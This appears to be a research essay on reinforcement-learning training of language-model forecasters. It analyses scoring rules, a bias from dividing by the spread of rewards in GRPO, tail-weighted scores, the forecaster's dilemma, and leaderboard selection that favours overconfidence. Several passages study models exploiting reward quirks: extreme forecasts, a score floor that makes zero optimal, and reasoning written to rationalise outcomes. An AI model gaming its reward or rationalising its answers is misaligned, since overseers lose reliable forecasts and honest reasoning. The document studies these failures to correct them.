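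Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²). They also used two scores whose threshold weights follow a beta distribution. Beta(8,8) concentrates the weight around 50%, and Beta(2,8) shifts it towards lower probabilities.

| Reward | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Ranking of events (0.5 is chance) |
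|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score significantly, but the table reports only one training run for each. When the team repeated the Brier and logarithmic training with three random seeds each, the logarithmic reward had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 compared with 0.1662), reversing their order. The Brier reward's advantage in ranking events also disappeared, with both at 0.7395. Models trained on the logarithmic reward were still better calibrated on average, although the worst of the three was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained model.

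The experiment provides little evidence about rare events, because 27% of the training events and a similar share of the test events happened. Suppose 100 of the test questions had concerned events with a true probability of 1%, and a model had answered 0.1% to all of them. Its expected Brier score would have been worse by 0.000008, while the three models trained on the Brier score differed from one another by up to 0.005. Its expected logarithmic score would have been worse by 0.0015, while the three models trained on that score differed by up to 0.009 (author's calculations). The calibration error wouldn't have revealed the mistake either, because it is computed with all forecasts below 10% in one bin.

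Because forecasts have a floor of 0.1%, a model also gets the same reward for answering one in a thousand as for one in a million, so the reward doesn't teach it to distinguish them. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe would need to know which probability is closer.

Beta(2,8) isn't suited to rare events, even though it sounds like the most suitable of the rewards. Its weight peaks at a probability of 12.5% and falls to zero at 0%. Below about 1.5%, it gives errors less weight than the Brier score does, and at 0.1% it gives them only about 7% as much (author's calculations, with both weights scaled to the same total).

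The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one, as one would expect after training on questions where most answers are No. In the researchers' breakdown of the errors, the largest improvement under every reward came from correcting the general level of the forecasts. A model can make that correction without learning to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

### Giving rare events more weight

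The simplest remedy is to multiply the reward on some questions, for example by 100 for everything about wars and pandemics. The reward stays proper if the trainer chooses these questions without looking at the outcomes or the forecasts. Answering 0.1% for a 1% event would then lower the expected reward by 0.0081, about as much as an ordinary error. But the multiplier also amplifies the effect of luck, and a set of 100 such questions would still contain no event 37% of the time.

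Weather forecasters have tested more refined versions. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained three kinds of model to predict wind speeds at 124 UK weather stations three days ahead. The models forecast a full probability distribution, and the usual training score in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "above 5 metres per second" and "above 6". The researchers tried two changes:

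- A tail-weighted score, which gives extra weight to thresholds above 12.5 metres per second, a speed that only about 2.5% of observations exceed.
- A tail-calibration penalty, which compares the forecasts of extreme winds with how often such winds occurred and how strong they were.

The table shows how much each change improved the models on later data. Negative numbers mean the result got worse.

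| Model | Change | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted score | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| | Penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
| Neural network | Weighted score | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
| | Penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Generative network | Weighted score | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |
| | Penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |

The weighted score looks like the better choice here, since it improved the tail by nearly half in all three models while barely worsening the usual score. The 187% deterioration is smaller than it seems, because the linear model was already well calibrated overall. In absolute terms, its tail improved by more than the rest got worse.

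An incidental result from Wessel and colleagues may matter more for language models. They trained the neural network 100 times with the usual score, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. The 100 networks had nearly the same average score and overall calibration, but some forecast extreme winds fairly well and others badly. The average score could not be used to tell which networks did well on extremes. Both changes to the usual training made the networks more alike in the tail. Nobody has repeated this experiment with language models trained on world events, but the penalty formulas give reason to expect the same.

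Extreme winds provide more training data than wars or pandemics. With 124 stations and 21 months of daily forecasts, the training data contained roughly 2,000 extreme observations (author's estimate, assuming no gaps). Even so, Wessel and colleagues wanted to study stronger winds but did not have enough data. A tail-calibration penalty also needs many forecasts at once, because it compares frequencies. In a batch of 32 questions about 1% events, the observed frequency would usually be zero.

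*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines much smaller probabilities, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The task is to estimate how often a small language model produces one particular token (a word or part of a word) when given random text. The score uses the threshold weight (*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*), where the small number *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Raising *α* gives rarer events more weight and penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The Brier score corresponds to *α* = 0, and for small probabilities the logarithmic score behaves like *α* = 1.

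| Score | Cost of the same relative error if the event is ten times rarer | Cost of overestimating tenfold, compared with underestimating tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Brier (*α* = 0) | 1/100 | 100 times as much |
| Logarithmic (*α* = 1) | 1/10 | About 5 times as much |
| *α* = 1.5 | About 1/3 | The same |
| *α* = 2 | Unchanged | About 1/5 as much |

(Author's calculations from their formulas, ignoring *ε*.)

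In the logarithmic row, a tenfold overestimate is penalized more on average than a tenfold underestimate, because the forecaster incurs a small penalty every time the event doesn't happen. This is surprising given the score's reputation. Tetlock and colleagues call it "extremely punitive toward missing tiny-probability events", which is true for a single missed event.

The choice of *α* changed which method scored best. At *α* = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's estimation method beat the alternatives on two of the three models and tied on the third. At *α* = 2, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. Both settings are proper, so a perfect estimate scores best under either one, and they differ only in which errors they penalize more. The method that overestimates might suit someone looking for catastrophic failures better than someone with a limited budget for investigating false alarms.

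Their full score can't be used to train on world events, because it multiplies each error by a factor that depends on the true probability. In their experiments, they estimated that probability by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs. Even then, the estimates for the rarest tokens rest on about four occurrences each, with a standard error of 48%. If a trainer left out the factor and computed the rest from outcomes alone, one event that the model had considered very unlikely would outweigh everything else in its training batch. At *α* = 2, an event that the model had given 0.1% would produce a penalty of about 990, compared with 6.9 under the logarithmic score (author's calculation).

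### Judging only the disasters

After a financial crash or a war, people often look for whoever predicted it. But if they judge forecasts only on the disasters that happened, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues called this problem the forecaster's dilemma in 2017.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 possible disasters happen. On those ten, a forecaster who always answers 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01, while one who always answers 1%, the correct rate, gets 0.98 (lower is better). Over all 1,000 questions, the first forecaster scores 0.80 and the second 0.0099 (author's calculations). The ranking reverses because the first comparison includes only the disasters that happened.

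A trainer could create the same incentive by accident. If the trainer gives ten times the weight to questions that resolved Yes, to make the most of the few disasters in the data, the best report for an event with a 1% chance rises to 9.2% (author's calculation). A training set built from famous crises has the same effect, as do the questions written from news reports in the previous section. The tail-weighted score avoids this because it gives extra weight to a range of wind speeds whether or not the wind reached it. Wessel and colleagues also tried a penalty based only on how strong the wind was when it passed the threshold, which ignored how often the model predicted that it would pass. Forecasts became much worse by every other measure, a result they compare to the forecaster's dilemma.

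Some people would accept false alarms in order to catch every disaster. Tetlock and colleagues describe this trade-off with rough curves based on tournament results, in a paper replying to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and others who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as useless for extreme risks. A superforecaster who wants to catch half of all events has to accept false alarms on 16% of the non-events, and one who wants to catch 99% has to accept them on 90%. With 10 disasters among 1,000 questions, the first would catch 5 disasters and raise 158 false alarms, while the second would catch nearly all 10 and raise 891 (author's calculations, which assume that this skill carries over to rare events). Preparing for every alarm would be extremely expensive. Tetlock and colleagues argue that anyone who prepares for some risks and dismisses others as frivolous is already implicitly judging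 their probabilities. Under proper scoring, forecasters report probabilities, and the people who bear the consequences decide when to sound the alarm.

### A 5% forecast that came true

In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Mathematicians had previously solved one of the seven problems. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to another, produced by an internal AI system. The paper shows that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, and it comes with a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

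If the event happens, the 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic score of −3.0. The forecast may still have been correct, because one in twenty events with a correct probability of 5% happens. Suppose someone was 90% sure beforehand that the correct probability was 5% and thought there was a 10% chance it was 30%. The event is six times as likely if 30% is correct, so seeing it happen raises the probability that 30% is correct from 10% to 40%. The 5% forecast is still more likely to be correct, at 60%.

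A single event is much stronger evidence against an extreme forecast than against a moderate one. If someone is 90% sure that an event's probability is 0.1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%, seeing the event happen once would lower their confidence in the 0.1% forecast to 15% (author's calculations). It would prove a forecast of zero wrong.

OpenAI's researchers were surprised too. The company had set its system on all six remaining problems a week earlier, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes its researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any". The model had been in training only since late August, so forecasters in early summer could not have known about it. They could have allowed for the possibility that such a model would appear, but we can't tell from the outcome alone whether 5%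 was high enough.

Judging forecasters by this example also risks repeating the forecaster's dilemma. The forecast became well known because the event happened, while 5% forecasts of things that didn't happen attract little attention. A fairer test uses many forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

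A pattern like this is better evidence of a real error than the Millennium forecast alone. If four out of twenty independent 5% forecasts came true, luck would be a poor explanation, because correct forecasts would produce such a result less than 2% of the time (author's calculation). But forecasts about AI are far from independent, and a single wrong belief about the speed of progress could account for most of the misses that Todd describes. A model trained on those questions would learn from one period of history to expect faster AI progress, and this correction would help only while progress kept exceeding expectations.

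## How the learning algorithm can push forecasts to extremes

A forecast gets the best average Brier or logarithmic score when it equals the true probability, however rare the event. But a common step in turning scores into advantages can give a forecast of 0.1% a higher average advantage than a correct forecast of 1%.

### Dividing by the spread of rewards

The examples so far used the simplest form of GRPO, in which the advantage of a rollout with reward *r* is *r* − (group mean). Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group differ:

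(*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation + *ε*).

Here *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation does less harm in mathematics. A school problem has one right answer, so dividing changes how much the problem counts relative to others, but not which of its rollouts do best. A forecasting question can resolve Yes or No, and the spread of rewards usually differs between the two. In the ceasefire example, with forecasts of 5%, 10%, 20% and 45%, the Brier rewards have a standard deviation of 0.081 if nobody signs and 0.229 if someone does. Dividing therefore multiplies the advantages by about 12 after a No but only about 4 after a Yes.

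| Forecast | Divided advantage if no ceasefire | Divided advantage if ceasefire | Average at a true 10% | Average without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.75 | −1.04 | +0.57 | +0.031 |
| 10% | +0.66 | −0.64 | +0.53 | +0.034 |
| 20% | +0.29 | +0.10 | +0.27 | +0.024 |
| 45% | −1.71 | +1.58 | −1.38 | −0.089 |

(Author's calculations.)

Without the division, training favours the correct forecast of 10%. With it, training favours 5%.

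Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out why. Let *p* be the true probability, *σ*₁ the spread of rewards in the group if the event happens and *σ*₀ the spread if it doesn't. The two outcomes should influence training in the proportion *p* to 1 − *p*. After the division, the proportion is roughly *p*/*σ*₁ to (1 − *p*)/*σ*₀. The model is then effectively training on an event with a different probability:

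(*p*/*σ*₁) / (*p*/*σ*₁ + (1 − *p*)/*σ*₀).

For the four ceasefire rollouts this comes to 3.8%. The Brier score is still proper, so it favours the forecasts closest to 3.8%.

The spread is usually smaller for the outcome that the model expects. Suppose all the rollouts are close to some forecast *q*. Raising a forecast slightly changes the Brier reward at a rate of 2(1 − *q*) if the event happens and −2*q* if it doesn't. When *q* is low, the rewards barely differ after a No and differ a lot after a Yes, so *σ*₁ and *σ*₀ are in the proportion 1 − *q* to *q*. The distorted target becomes

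*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

The logarithmic score gives the same result because its rates of change, 1/*q* and −1/(1 − *q*), are in the same proportion. Any other smooth proper score also gives this result (author's derivation), so choosing a different one doesn't solve the problem.

| True probability, already learned correctly | Distorted target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
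| 2% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% |

(Author's calculations, ignoring *ε*.)

When a model correctly forecasts 2% for an event, training pushes that forecast towards a target of 0.04%. The target falls with the forecast, and is 0.02% when the forecast reaches 1%. For any event with a true probability below 50%, the target is below the current forecast, so the forecasts keep falling until they reach the lowest value allowed or the rollouts stop differing. If the true probability is above 50%, the forecasts keep rising instead.

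The division makes the updates from a coin-flip question and a question about a 1% event about equal in size. Without it, the coin-flip question can produce an update a thousand times larger. But the division also makes a Yes count about as much as a No within the same question. The next table shows four rollouts on a 1% event with the logarithmic reward.

| Forecast | Advantage after a No | Advantage after a Yes | Average without the division | Average with the division |
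|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.011 | −1.83 | −0.008 | +0.91 |
| 0.5% | +0.007 | −0.22 | +0.004 | +0.58 |
| 1% | +0.002 | +0.47 | +0.006 | +0.14 |
| 3% | −0.019 | +1.57 | −0.003 | −1.63 |

(Author's calculations, invented forecasts.)

Without the division, one large update after a Yes balances 99 small updates after Nos, and the correct forecast has the highest average reward. The division shrinks the update after a Yes to the size of an update after a No, so the 99 updates after Nos outweigh it.

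### Overconfidence in trained models

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of Yes answers drawn at random between 0% and 100%. Their stand-in for a language model only chose one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for each category. They trained it with the logarithmic reward using four algorithms: standard GRPO, GRPO without the division, PPO and RLOO. PPO and RLOO don't divide either. PPO learns to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction, while RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts.

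With standard GRPO, the model ended up forecasting 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category above it. The other three methods gave well-calibrated forecasts.

The second test used real biological data. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity with CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. The correct answer was Yes for half the examples. The test set contained genes the model had not seen in training.

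| Task | Algorithm | Calibration error | Ranking of events (0.5 is chance) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| | GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| CRISPR | GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| | GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

Accuracy here means the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%. Changing a forecast from 70% to 99% leaves it on the same side, so a trainer who monitored only accuracy would miss the problem. The ranking gets worse because the model gives the same forecast to a 5% event and a 40% one.

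The CRISPR comparison somewhat overstates what a careful trainer would lose. The researchers wanted to see where the standard GRPO model would end up, so they evaluated it late in training, at the same point as the others, although its validation score had started to fall much earlier. Stopping early would have limited the damage. Their theory suggests that the bias grows during training. When forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the two spreads are equal and the division does no harm. The bias appears once the forecasts start to concentrate around the right answer.

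*AlphaBet* extends the formula to questions with several possible outcomes. If outcome *k* has probability *p*ₖ and the rewards have spread *σ*ₖ when it happens, the distorted target for that outcome is

(*p*ₖ/(*σ*ₖ + *ε*)) / (the sum of the same expression over all outcomes).

The target is correct only if all the spreads are equal. Subtracting the group mean never changes the target. With 16 rollouts, it shrinks the average update by one-sixteenth without changing its direction. Both results apply to a single update with the evidence held fixed, and the formula that includes the division also assumes a large group.

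The distortion can also make forecasts less extreme. If an event has a true probability of 30% and the rollouts are clustered near 60%, the target is 39%, which is closer to 50% than the truth is. With more than two outcomes, the division can raise the forecast for an unlikely one. Suppose an election has two favourites and an outsider with a 5% chance. The rollouts nearly agree about the outsider but disagree about the favourites, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the outsider wins, all the rollouts get nearly the same reward, and the division magnifies the small differences between them. This raises the target for the outsider to about 25% (author's calculations). *AlphaBet* proves that the division makes forecasts more extreme whenever more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

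The same paper tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched for news before forecasting. The researchers trained it separately on the Brier and logarithmic rewards, each with and without the division, and kept everything else fixed. The paper's version of the Brier score covers several outcomes and runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Division | Invalid forecasts, out of 3,188 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
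|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| | No | 3 | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 10 | 0.779 | −2.127 |
| | No | 13 | 0.687 | −1.542 |

Both models trained with the division did worse than the untrained model, which had a Brier score of 0.731 in the paper's main test. With the Brier reward, about half of the gap between the models trained with and without the division comes from invalid forecasts, which get the worst possible score (author's calculation). With the logarithmic reward, both versions made similar numbers of invalid forecasts, so nearly all of the gap comes from the probabilities. Among valid forecasts, the models picked the right outcome about equally often with and without the division (p = 0.099 and 0.114). In the paper's breakdown of the errors, the damage is mainly to calibration, and the forecasts in these runs became too extreme.

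The May 2025 version of *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports results on about 3,300 ordinary news questions. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share was 7.9%. The paper quotes one rollout that gave an event a probability of 1 "unless I'm missing something".

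The share of extreme forecasts alone doesn't show which model was better, because many questions deserve a forecast below 10%. For rare events, a model that avoids low forecasts would be no more useful than one that overuses them. The Brier scores were close, at 0.210 with the division and 0.206 without it.

The problem also appears outside forecasting. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) measured how well the confidence a model expresses in words matches its actual uncertainty. Removing the division improved an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.06 on average.

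### One outcome per question

Removing the division corrects the average update, but individual updates still depend mostly on luck. In the ceasefire example, the advantage of the 10% rollout exceeds that of the 5% rollout by 0.0025 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across outcomes. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 580 independent questions of this kind (author's calculation). Sampling more rollouts per question, or forecasting an event on several dates as *AlphaBet* does, barely helps because the forecasts all share the same outcome.

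In the 2025 study, removing the division was not enough to produce good calibration with 10,000 training questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.118 before training to about 0.097. A model trained without the division on a larger set, with 100,000 extra questions, reached 0.050. That run also included some safeguards, described below, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

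Levy found stronger signs that random outcomes hurt training. After the two runs on randomly labelled mathematics problems described earlier, Levy repeated the experiment with more random seeds. The models trained on random labels matched the original answers about 65% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. That was slightly below the 67.5% for a model rewarded only for formatting its answer, and well below the 75% for a model trained on the true answers. In another experiment, models trained on the outcomes of real events ended up forecasting a probability of 50% for every question.

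But Levy had left the division in, and wrote in an October 2026 note that this weakens the outcome-based results. The mathematics answers were all between 25 and 75, and the division would push forecasts away from them, towards 0 or 100. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of random labels from that of the division. The division is a less convincing explanation for the models that answered 50% to everything, since it normally pushes forecasts away from the middle.

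Training on prediction-market prices instead of outcomes can reduce the randomness. The LessWrong post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* found this more stable but switched to real outcomes because market prices have their own limits and biases.

A single outcome is also weak evidence about which part of a long rollout was useful. A rollout may contain a good search, a misread article and a lucky guess, but GRPO gives every word the same advantage. Xu and colleagues call this weak credit assignment and warn that training on outcomes alone may, in some setups, encourage a model to fall back on base rates. For rare events, that would mean giving the same low forecast whether or not there are warning signs.

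### When the rollouts agree

If all eight rollouts forecast 1%, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero, whatever the outcome. The model learns nothing from the question, even if the right forecast was 5%. This holds with or without the division. The model can improve only if at least one rollout makes a better forecast by chance, which becomes less likely as training makes the forecasts more alike.

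The choice of score may affect how soon this happens. In the 2026 comparison of five scores, all without the division, Turtel and colleagues found that the model trained on the logarithmic reward had the least random variation in its forecasts. Consistent forecasts are useful to someone who will ask only once, but they leave fewer differences for further training to reinforce.

The division also amplifies differences between nearly identical forecasts, even though those differences may be meaningless. If a question resolves No, two rollouts at 1.9% and 2.1% get Brier advantages of +0.00004 and −0.00004 without the division. With it, they get almost +1 and −1, the same as rollouts at 20% and 80% (author's calculations).

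Chandak and colleagues found a related problem on open-ended questions, where the model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. Under their Brier reward, a correct answer scores only 0.2 more than a wrong one at 10% confidence, but 1.8 more at 90% (author's calculations). An unsure model therefore has little reason to search for a better answer. Adding a fixed bonus for correct answers raised accuracy without worsening the Brier score on the validation set, and the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. For yes-or-no questions, they used the Brier score alone. A bonus for being on the right side of 50% would do little to improve forecasts of rare events, because a forecaster can nearly always get it by forecasting below 50%.

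### A rare Yes

A batch of 32 questions like the 1% example has a 72% chance of containing no events (author's calculation). Without the division, every update in a batch with no events favours the lowest forecasts. When an event happens, one very large update favours the highest forecast, 3%, over the correct one. The forecasts would tend to drift down for several batches and then jump up.

Limiting these large updates can undo part of the fix. Trainers often cap the size of each update to keep training stable, as Turtel and colleagues did in 2025. If only the updates after a Yes are large enough to reach the cap, the cap shrinks them and leaves the updates after a No unchanged. Like a weaker version of the division, this would push forecasts of rare events too low. This is an inference from the arithmetic and has not been observed in trained forecasters.

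Bereket and Leskovec did test a different limit, which restricts how far repeated updates on the same rollouts can change the model. This limit caused no noticeable bias, even at a strict setting. But the event rates in their synthetic data were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and half the CRISPR examples had the answer Yes, so neither test shows what happens when nearly every answer is No.

### Does forecasting reward extreme guesses?

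Lee and colleagues argue that forecasting has a "simple reward structure". They write that it is nearly impossible to get the right answer in mathematics and programming without sound reasoning. A forecasting model, however, can move its answer towards 0% or 100% and get a higher reward whenever it guesses the outcome correctly. They worry that training then gives the model little incentive to learn to search and reason well.

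This argument is incomplete for questions the model sees only once, because a proper reward without the division penalizes unjustified confidence on average.

The argument is stronger when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly. A model that has memorised the outcome gets the best reward by answering 0% or 100%. Turtel and colleagues avoided this memorisation in 2025. But repetition doesn't always cause this problem. The CRISPR models went through their training data up to 16 times, and those trained without the division were still well calibrated on new genes.

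It is also stronger for rare events, where an unjustified forecast of 0% adds almost nothing to the expected Brier score. Careful reasoning could still improve the score if it separated the more dangerous cases from the rest, but the model would need many events to learn that.

Some evidence suggests that the reward does little to constrain the reasoning. In the 2026 comparison, the untrained model wrote an average of 663 tokens per answer, the model trained on the Brier reward wrote 1,089, and the one trained on the logarithmic reward wrote 454. Yet the two trained models had nearly the same Brier score. Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse, but the similar scores don't show whether it was sound. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their models' calibrated forecasts don't necessarily reflect rigorous reasoning about uncertainty. Xu and colleagues say that rewarding a single outcome can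 teach a model to write reasoning that rationalises the outcome.

### Guard-rails

Removing the division created a different problem for Turtel and colleagues in 2025. Large errors kept their full effect on training, and some rollouts turned into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence. The upper limit on the Brier score did not prevent this.

The run with 100,000 extra questions used a program that reduced the reward if a response contained out-of-place foreign text or nonsense, or failed to explain its forecast. It also had a limit on response length and a rule for stopping training early. Gibberish became less common, and 13.1% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%. Many forecasts that had been close to 0% were now above 0%.

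These checks mostly concern the text, so a fluent English paragraph that ends in an unjustified 0% would pass all of them. The change in the forecasts may have come from the larger dataset, since the researchers changed the checks and the dataset at the same time.

Another common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. Turtel and colleagues used this penalty in 2025 but dropped it in the 2026 comparison, because it makes the model trade forecast quality against similarity to the earlier version. Bereket and Leskovec included a small penalty in their CRISPR training, and it didn't prevent the overconfidence caused by the division.

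A floor under the logarithmic score can encourage extreme forecasts. In the 2026 comparison, the floor only made all forecasts below 0.1% equally good, but *AlphaBet*'s logarithmic runs applied a floor only to the probability of the outcome that happened. A forecast of exactly zero then gets a perfect score after a No and a penalty limited by the floor after a Yes. The paper proves that forecasting zero has a better expected score than the honest forecast when the event's true probability is below the floor. With a floor of 0.1%, zero is the best forecast for any event with a true probability below about 0.27% (author's calculation).

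## Why selection favours long shots and ignored disasters

Even if the reward favours accurate probabilities, a developer can end up with an overconfident forecaster by choosing the wrong version of a model. Training produces many saved copies, called checkpoints, and developers usually release the one with the best test score. Users then look for the system at the top of a leaderboard. Both choices reward coming first, but the forecasts with the best expected score are often not the ones most likely to come first. Contest prizes and training methods that keep only the best of several rollouts create the same problem.

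### Betting on one election

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions about next year's economic policy, and the result of one election decides all of them. Each of two parties has a 50% chance of winning. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A forecaster who assumes that one party will win answers only 0% or 100%, and scores 0 if that party wins and 1 if it loses. This forecaster averages 0.5, which is twice as bad as 0.25, but still beats the honest forecaster half the time.

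If two models commit to different parties, one of them always gets a perfect score and the honest model never comes first. If models choose a party at random, five of them keep the honest model out of first place 97% of the time. Against honest rivals, even a model that leans only slightly towards one party, answering 60% or 40%, wins half the time. Its average score is 0.26, barely worse than the honest model's 0.25 (author's calculations).

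Paleka and colleagues formalise this with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether a series of other coins will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. Each of three forecasters gives one forecast and repeats it for every flip. The table shows their expected logarithmic score per flip (higher is better).

| Forecast of heads | Coins favour heads | Coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
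| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best score on average, but whichever way the hidden coin lands, some other forecaster has a higher expected score. The honest forecaster comes first 14% of the time with 10 flips but only about 4% with 100 (author's calculations), because the extra flips reveal more about the same hidden coin without adding another one.

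A training set can have this problem even if nobody ranks models. If it covers a single election, the rollouts that assumed the actual winner get the best reward on every related question. The honest forecast would get a higher average reward over many elections, but the model trains on only one. This effect follows from the reward.

### What contestants do

People do bet this way to win contests. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) describes a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 questions about the coming year. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, wrote of trying to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. Kupyn thought the other entrants were underestimating the risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. Kupyn therefore gave higher forecasts on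 these questions than each deserved on its own, since "last place was no worse than second". Kupyn expected that these forecasts would have scored much worse than the average entrant's if Russia had not invaded. The eighth-place entrant also admitted to being overconfident on purpose.

It is hard to tell how much the strategy helped. Kupyn may simply have judged the risk of invasion better than most people. Also, one of the third-place entrants credited the opposite approach, giving extra weight to "business as usual".

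*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a more systematic case. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games built one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true probability distributions competed against 30 less accurate players. This forecaster had a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three when reporting truthfully, 16.2% when distorting one answer, and 17.3% when distorting two. The two higher figures are the best results from many simulated distortions, so they are probably slightly too high. Distorting a single answer helped much less in tournaments with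 more than about ten questions.

In another of their simulations, 35 forecasters answered ten yes-or-no questions. Five skilled forecasters each picked the question whose probability they thought was closest to 50% and randomly changed their answer to 0% or 100%. This group finished in the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly finished there least often. Even unskilled forecasters did better, because their large errors were sometimes lucky.

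Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far better than the rest can gain by giving more moderate forecasts than they believe, however many independent questions there are. Suppose one forecaster knows that the likelier answer to each of 90 questions has a 60% chance, while all the others answer 50%. Reporting 55% instead of 60% raises the chance of beating them from 83% to 92% (author's calculation). The moderate forecasts have a worse expected score but reduce the risk of losing the lead through bad luck. Weaker forecasters gain from more extreme forecasts, because they need luck to catch up. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts.

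### Lucky winners

Selection can favour overconfidence even when no forecaster is trying to win. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. Each contestant missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, between 0 and 30 percentage points, in a random direction on each question. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. They all gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate contestants happened to err towards the outcomes that occurred. When even the best contestants made larger errors, the winners ranked higher in accuracy.

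Aldous also gives an example that could apply to checkpoints. On 100 fair coin flips, a forecaster who randomly answers 40% or 60% has about a 15% chance of beating one who always answers 50%. If a developer tested 20 checkpoints that guessed this way alongside one that always answered 50%, at least one of the 20 would beat it 96% of the time (author's calculation). In practice, checkpoints from the same training run share many errors, so the effect would be smaller.

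No one has established that trained language models bet on shared outcomes. Paleka and colleagues call it unclear, noting that current models are not very consistent across questions, which makes it hard for them to stick to one assumption about an election. Only people have been documented using the strategy deliberately. But on a leaderboard with many models, an overconfident one could still come first by luck, and its score would then overstate its ability.

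### Ignoring disasters

The opposite mistake is to treat unlikely events as impossible. As with the 1% events discussed earlier, a forecaster whose probabilities are too low beats an accurate one whenever none of the events happens. If a test asks about 20 independent disasters, each with a 2% chance of happening, a model that always answers 0% has a 67% chance of beating one that correctly answers 2% (author's calculation).

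Investors have a similar problem with fund managers who hide the risk of a crash. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, imagine a manager called Oz who starts a fund with $100 million. Oz sells contracts that pay $1 million each if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each contract sells for $100,000, its fair price. Oz sells about 111 of them and keeps the proceeds and the original $100 million in government bonds, which is enough to pay every buyer if the event happens.

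In a year without the event, the fund gains 15.5%, compared with 4% from the bonds alone. If the event happens, investors lose about 95% of their money. Oz has no skill, but the fund has a 59% chance of lasting five years without a crash, and Oz can expect to earn over $19 million in fees during that time.

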